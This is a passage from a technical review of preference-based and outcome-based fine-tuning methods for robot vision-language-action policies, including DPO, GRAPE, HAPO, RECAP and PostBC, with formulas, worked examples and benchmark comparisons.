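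Most of the experiments use one of two VLAs, OpenVLA or $\pi_{0.5}$. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, outputs each action as a series of tokens, as a language model does with words. $\pi_{0.5}$, from the company Physical Intelligence, generates a short stretch of continuous movement all at once.

### What DPO assumes about actions

DPO requires the probabilities of the preferred and rejected behaviours under the policy. A language model's token probabilities can be multiplied to get these, but $\pi_{0.5}$ uses flow matching, which makes them much harder to compute. It starts from random noise $x_0$ and moves it towards an action $x_1$ in ten small steps, with the network predicting the direction and speed at each step. Computing the probability of an action would require tracking how every step expands or contracts the space of possible actions, which takes too much computation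 to repeat throughout training.

Liu (2026), in *CrossVLA*, replaces the log-probability with a measure of how well the network predicts the path to an action:

$$\log\tilde p_\theta(x_1\mid o)=-\frac14\sum_{t}\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,o)-(x_1-x_0)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $o$ is the robot's observation, $x_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the noise to the action, $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity, and $x_1-x_0$ is the correct velocity. The sum is over four values of $t$. A network that accurately predicts the path to an action will probably produce that action more often, but the score is only a proxy for the true log-probability.

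The stand-in is easier to exploit because DPO trains on the difference between the two actions' scores. Suppose the errors for the preferred and rejected actions both start at 0.30. Training could lower the first to 0.25 and raise the second to 0.40, which creates a gap of 0.15. It could also create the same gap by raising them to 0.35 and 0.50, but the policy would then be worse at producing the preferred action.

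OpenVLA has token probabilities, but they don't measure physical error. The model divides each of seven action dimensions into 256 bins. Suppose the correct bin is 128 and the policy gives it 40% probability. The other 60% might go to bin 129, which moves the arm almost exactly as intended, or to bin 250, which could drive it into the table. The correct bin has the same log-probability in both cases.

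DPO also assumes that both behaviours respond to the same situation, which is why $Z(x)$ cancels. This is hard to arrange with a physical robot because nobody can recreate a scene exactly. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) identify this problem and the mismatch between token probabilities and physical error as the two main obstacles to preference training for token-based VLAs.

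### When luck decides the comparison

Comparing whole rollouts raises another problem, because a rollout depends on luck as well as on the policy. Suppose a robot can throw a ball at a basket in only one way, and half its throws go in. A hit has a reward of 1, a miss has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Applied to whole trajectories, the solution formula multiplies the weight of a hit by $e^2$ and leaves the weight of a miss unchanged, so hits make up 88% of the ideal distribution. No policy can achieve this, because the robot has only one throw and can't control whether it goes in.

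DPO can't learn anything useful from comparing a lucky throw with an unlucky one. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the DPO loss, so if the robot acted identically in both throws, the loss is the same for every policy. Real throws differ slightly, so DPO trains the policy to favor the successful throw's movements over the other's, even though luck decided the outcome. With enough comparisons, these errors should mostly average out.

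But a comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was, and more data doesn't fix that. Suppose 90% of throws now go in, for a reward of 1, and the rest break a window, for a reward of −9. The robot can also place the ball in the basket, which always has a reward of 0.6. The average reward for a throw is 0, so placing is better. Yet under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters prefer the throw in 54% of comparisons between the two, because most throws go in.

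If the starting policy places the ball half the time, DPO with unlimited comparisons would lower that to 42%. The correct figure is 77%, which comes from applying the formula to each action's expected reward. A separate reward model could in principle do better, because it can learn to assign a very low reward to a broken window, and reinforcement learning can then estimate how often throwing breaks one.

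### Ranking whole rollouts

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2024) applies DPO to whole rollouts of OpenVLA. It sums the log-probability ratios of all the actions in a rollout, and the two rollouts in a pair only have to start from the same state. A rollout can still be preferred because of luck, but nobody has to recreate a scene halfway through a task.

GRAPE's stated aim is to align robots with human preferences, but no person ranks the rollouts. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and identifies important points in the scene, and a language model writes formulas that penalise collisions and other bad behaviour in each stage. The final score combines these penalties with a success flag and the policy's own log-probability for the rollout. Including the log-probability is a little odd, since it favours whatever the policy was already likely to do. GRAPE then pairs each of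 the $m$ best rollouts with each of the $m$ worst, so ten rollouts can supply 25 pairs.

On 28 real-robot tasks, GRAPE succeeded 52.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for OpenVLA after ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations, a gain of 19 percentage points (57% in relative terms). On the familiar tasks in this set, success rose from 45% to 67.5%. The average gain over the same baseline was 13.6 points in one simulator but only 2.7 in another. The much larger figures in the abstract, 51.79% for familiar tasks and 60.36% for unseen ones, appear to be relative improvements.

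Changing the penalties also changed what the robot learned. Penalties aimed at safety reduced the collision rate by 44% in relative terms, and penalties aimed at efficiency made rollouts 11% shorter.

These are some of the best results for a DPO-style method on a VLA, but they don't isolate the effect of preferences. The baseline was trained only on demonstrations, while GRAPE also used the policy's own attempts at the tasks and information about which ones succeeded. Imitating the successful attempts might have given much of the same benefit. In the real-robot experiments of Torne and colleagues, that simpler approach did about as well as training on overall human preferences.

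### Good and bad actions without pairs

Xia and colleagues avoid pairs altogether. Their method, HAPO, only needs to know whether each action was desirable. It defines

$$r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o)},$$

and training increases $\lambda_D\,\sigma(r-z_0)$ for desirable actions and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-r)$ for undesirable ones, where $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference. The policy therefore makes good actions more likely than the reference does, and bad actions less likely.

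The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ address the problem of neighbouring bins by focusing training on physically significant mistakes. HAPO converts the tokens back into movements and measures the physical distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. It gives a desirable action more weight when the policy's movement is far from it, and an undesirable action more weight when the policy's movement is close to it.

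Human takeovers supply the labels. HAPO marks the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable, so nobody compares two behaviours.

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on 300 expert demonstrations for four simulated tasks, then collected 50 trajectories per task with human takeovers. The table shows success rates. DAgger and Sirius imitate the new data. TPO is GRAPE's loss for whole rollouts, and KTO is an existing language-model method that also learns from unpaired labels.

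| Method | Coffee | Stack three | Three-piece assembly | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 44% | 46% | 44% | 28% | 40.5% |
| DAgger | 42% | 50% | 36% | 28% | 39% |
| Sirius | 34% | 52% | 34% | 38% | 39.5% |
| DPO | 52% | 46% | 28% | 22% | 37% |
| TPO | 54% | 54% | 40% | 18% | 41.5% |
| KTO | 48% | 52% | 46% | 32% | 44.5% |
| HAPO | 60% | 54% | 46% | 32% | 48% |

(The paper prints KTO's average as 43.5%, but its four scores average 44.5%.)

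HAPO improved on the starting policy by 7.5 percentage points. Every score is an even percentage, which suggests 50 trials per task. If so, the gain could be partly due to chance, and the gap between HAPO and KTO certainly could be.

DPO did worst, but this was not a fair test of it, because its rejected actions were the policy's own predictions with random noise added rather than mistakes the robot had actually made. TPO used real mistakes and did slightly better than the starting policy, though it scored ten points lower on one task.

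HAPO also improved $\pi_0$-FAST, a different token-based VLA, by 8 points on one task and 10 on another. On a real arm fitting a square piece onto a stick, HAPO raised the success rate from 65% to 85% (13 to 17 of 20 trials). With the stick in unfamiliar positions, the success rate rose from 25% to 55%.

HAPO also provides some evidence for the anchoring claim. Xia and colleagues trained the policies on altered versions of three tasks, with a few demonstrations of the originals mixed in, and then tested them on the originals. The starting policy succeeded 39.3% of the time. DAgger lowered this to 30.7% and Sirius to 28%, while KTO left it unchanged and HAPO raised it to 45.3%. Here the starting policy had skills worth keeping, and a method that ties the new policy to the old one kept them. But the tie isn't enough by itself, since DPO also has one and lowered the success rate to 33.3%.

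### DPO on a flow-based policy

Liu tested the substitute for log-probabilities on $\pi_{0.5}$ in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and tuning produced no measured gain over Liu's own rerun of the original policy. Both policies scored 100%, 98%, 100% and 94% on the benchmark's four parts. Liu reports a gain of 1.15 percentage points by comparing the tuned policy's overall success rate of 98% with the published result for $\pi_{0.5}$.

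The experiment shows that DPO can run on a flow-based policy without damaging it. It doesn't show that the substitute fails, because training was stable and a policy that already succeeds 98% of the time has little room to improve.

OpenVLA had more room to improve. With a standard DPO loss and real token probabilities, its average success rate on the same benchmark rose from 62.75% to 73.2%. That is still below OpenVLA's published average of 76.5% without any preference training. Liu attributes the low baseline to sampling settings that made the model's actions more random.

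The preference pairs may have partly corrected for those settings. Liu took about 200 pairs per part of the benchmark from the policy's own rollouts, not from people, and used random noise to make the rejected actions. Learning to prefer clean movements to noisy ones should make a policy less random, which is useful if its sampling was too random, but it is very different from learning what people want.

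### Ratings from a person with a knife and a potato

In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) attached a knife to a robot arm and taught it to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes. This study fits the chatbot recipe better in one respect, because a person judges how well the robot did something it can already do. A peel can be too thick, ragged or broken even when the skin comes off, and it would be hard to write a formula that covers all these flaws.

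Lin and colleagues started with policies that were not VLAs, which they trained on 50 to 200 demonstrations using cameras and a force sensor. These policies succeeded at least 60% of the time. One expert then labelled the recordings, choosing one of six thickness categories for every half-second and scoring each whole peel for overall quality. The feedback therefore consisted of human ratings rather than pairwise choices.

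A reward model learned to predict the ratings. The researchers then froze the starting policy and trained a small network to add corrections to its actions. The network imitated the recorded actions, with each action weighted by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\beta r_t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r_t}\big]},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that moment. This is the same kind of exponential reweighting as in the solution formula, except that a larger $\beta$ now makes the reward count for more. A penalty on the size of the corrections keeps the robot close to its original behaviour. The method needs no action probabilities and no pairs from the same state, so it avoids most of DPO's difficulties.

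The finished system succeeded in every test on the three kinds of produce it had trained on. Lin and colleagues report that preference fine-tuning improved performance by "up to 40%", but they don't specify in the abstract whether this is relative or in percentage points. The fine-tuning comparisons used only five trials each, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain either way.

The result still suggests that human judgements can refine a physical skill even without a broad prior, as long as the demonstrations already contain good examples to imitate. The method couldn't teach a stroke that nobody had demonstrated, because it only reweights recorded actions.

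### Why π*0.6 learns from outcomes and corrections

The most impressive results with a pretrained robot policy don't use pairwise preferences. In $\pi^*_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a successor to $\pi_{0.5}$ to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. They needed a method that works on flow-based policies, can reuse data from demonstrations and older versions of the policy, and learns from bad attempts as well as good ones. DPO can learn from bad attempts but doesn't work well on flow-based policies. They didn't test pairwise preferences, so their results don't prove that outcomes are a better source of feedback than preferences.

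The method is called RECAP. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished, counting failed attempts as very long ones. RECAP then uses these predictions to judge each action by whether it brought success closer than expected.

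Suppose the value function predicts that the robot will need 300 more steps to fold a shirt, and 50 steps later it predicts 200. The robot has done 100 steps' worth of work in 50, so its advantage over that stretch is $300-200-50=50$. If the shirt slips instead and the prediction rises to 400, the advantage is $300-400-50=-150$. These predictions can be wrong, but they turn one label for the whole attempt into information about particular moments, which a single preference between two long videos doesn't provide.

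RECAP then trains the policy to imitate all the data, good and bad, with a short text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. Operator corrections always get the positive label. When the robot is in use, its instructions include the positive label. No step requires the exact probability of an action.

This turns out to be closely related to the formula behind RLHF. In general, the improved policy is

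$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid \text{positive},o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ again sets how strongly the feedback counts, and the simplest case is $\beta=1$. Suppose the robot grips a shirt by the collar in 20% of the data, but in 60% of the examples with a positive label. Asking for positive actions then makes it grip the collar 60% of the time. If the data contained no collar grips, the label couldn't produce them. So RECAP still selects from existing behaviour, and operators can add to what is available.

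The starting policy was unusually rich because it had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and robots, plus images and text from the web. Practice on the real robots then more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items it completed per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains are relative to a policy already trained on demonstrations of the same task. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In longer runs, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

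RECAP could also fix a specific mistake. The starting policy often folded one T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without operator corrections, the robot folded it properly 97% of the time. At up to 200 seconds per attempt, though, the practice could have taken as much as 67 hours of robot time.

Corrections alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Amin and colleagues point out that taking over from the robot disrupts the task, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it does little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot behaviors it wouldn't try on its own. Otherwise, the robot explores through the randomness already in its policy. They consider this reasonable when the starting policy behaves sensibly.

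### The same data, four methods

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compare these approaches most directly in *SimPT*. They fine-tuned a copy of $\pi_{0.5}$ on 50 demonstrations of each of seven simulated tasks, then ran it to collect failures. A motion planner with access to the exact state of the scene then resumed from a saved state and finished the task. They trained every method on the same failures and corrections for the same number of steps, and tested each one 1,400 times.

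| Method | What it learns from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitates the corrections | 82.1% |
| RECAP | Advantages of all actions | 76.5% |
| FlowPRO | Corrections preferred to failures, with a limit on how far their scores can move | 71.9% |
| Starting policy | No further training | 67.3% |
| DPO with imitation | Corrections preferred to failures | 63.1% |

DPO made the policy about 4 percentage points worse, while imitation improved it by almost 15. The policy used a pretrained network, a program supplied the corrections for free, and the simulator could return to the same state, so the result can't be blamed on a missing prior, expensive raters or misleading video.

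FlowPRO uses much the same preferences as DPO but limits how strongly training can push the scores of preferred and rejected actions, and it did almost 9 points better. This suggests that DPO training reduced the loss in a way that didn't improve the policy, perhaps by widening the gap between the scores without making good actions more likely. DPO also trained on a fixed dataset here, which the coverage theorems predict is harder than training on fresh comparisons.

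Still, the comparison favours imitation because the planner finished 98.9% of the failed attempts, which gave the robot excellent demonstrations to copy. Preferences should be more useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it. The average ranking also didn't hold on every task, since DPO did best at placing an empty cup and FlowPRO did best at hitting a block with a hammer.

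RECAP's weakness in this test was noise in its value function. Wang and colleagues smoothed the value function's predictions over time and made each prediction with a network that hadn't trained on the same attempt. In simulation, this added only about 3 points. A real robot that learned to plug in an Ethernet cable from human corrections succeeded in 18 of 25 scenarios (72%) with the original method and 24 (96%) with the new one.

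### How much behaviour do these policies start with?

A large pretrained network doesn't guarantee a rich prior for the task. In the HAPO experiments, OpenVLA's success rate on three-piece assembly fell from 44% to 10% with wood-grained blocks instead of red ones, which suggests that its prior for this task was not very broad.

Imitation can also discard behaviour that the demonstrator does have. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, prove that a cloned policy can give zero probability to actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes. In the simplest case, with separate situations and a fixed list of actions, cloning gives each action the probability

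$$\frac{T(s,a)}{T(s)},$$

where $T(s)$ counts how often situation $s$ appears in the demonstrations and $T(s,a)$ counts how often the demonstrator then took action $a$.

Suppose someone picks up a bottle from above 90% of the time and from the side 10% of the time. Ten demonstrations have a 35% chance of containing no side grasps, in which case the cloned policy will never try one. If the robot later faces a low shelf where only a side grasp fits, ranking its rollouts, however carefully, can't show that side grasps work, because none of the rollouts contains one.

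Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would restore the missing grasp but spoil actions that the robot has learned well. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add randomness where the demonstrations leave the most doubt. With $A$ possible actions, their simplest formula is

$$\frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A}.$$

In the example, this gives the side grasp a probability of 1 in 12. With a thousand demonstrations and no side grasps, the probability would be about 1 in 1,000. They prove that mixing this policy with ordinary cloning can keep the demonstrator's actions available with almost no loss of initial performance. For real robots, they train many networks on different samples of the demonstrations and add more noise to the training actions where the networks disagree. Rudner and colleagues wanted a reference policy to have this pattern of uncertainty.

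The table compares ordinary cloning with this method, called PostBC, before and after further training on automatic or human judgements of success rather than preferences. A network learned from past attempts which actions tend to succeed. The robot then sampled several actions from its policy and took the one the network rated highest.

| Tasks | Cloning: before | Cloning: after | PostBC: before | PostBC: after |
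|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm: pick up a banana | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Real arm: put corn in a pot | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| 16 simulated tasks | 22% | 36% | 24% | 63% |

The simulated results are more striking. The two policies began with nearly the same success rate, but one improved by 14 percentage points and the other by 40. As with the Bleeding Edge policy, average success is a poor predictor of how much a policy can gain from feedback.

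Another test supports the selection claim. On a simulated lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy to gather experience and another to propose actions. When ordinary cloning gathered the experience and PostBC proposed the actions, the robot succeeded 83% of the time. When the two policies swapped roles, it succeeded 29% of the time, which suggests that judging actions well helps little when there are few good ones to choose from.

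These policies were smaller than VLAs, and the ones on the real arm were trained on only ten demonstrations. Broad pretraining might preserve a wider range of behaviours. But developers commonly fine-tune a VLA on a few dozen demonstrations before collecting feedback, which could narrow that range again.

Human takeovers can supply actions that the policy lacks. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FailPoint-X* with a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ they had trained on 2,520 demonstrations of simulated household tasks. They recorded its failures, and one operator took over from points near the start of each failure. This produced 2,400 successful recoveries from about 14 hours of active control. They then restarted different policies from the middle of failures that none of the policies had seen in training.

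The original policy recovered from 22.2% of these failures on the three easier difficulty levels. More training on the old demonstrations barely changed that rate (22.5%), while imitating the takeovers raised it to 51.9%. The difference was larger for failures from which the original policy had never recovered in three tries. Policies that imitated the takeovers recovered from those 46.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% for policies with extra demonstration training. So the pretrained policy lacked useful behaviour that more practice at the ordinary task didn't supply.

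Learning from failures as well as successes, by estimating the value of each action, gave no clear further benefit. The recovery rate was 53.5%, compared with 51.9% when learning from successes alone. Li and colleagues didn't test pairwise preferences.

From ordinary starting positions, the policy that imitated the takeovers succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the original policy. Forgetting the tasks doesn't fully explain the drop. The operator's controls moved the arm slowly, so the policy learned to move slowly too, and about three-quarters of its attempts ran out of time. When Li and colleagues mixed the original demonstrations back in, success from ordinary starts was 27.5% and recovery was 45.3%. Under a stricter time limit, even the mixed policy succeeded from ordinary starts only 2.7% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the original.
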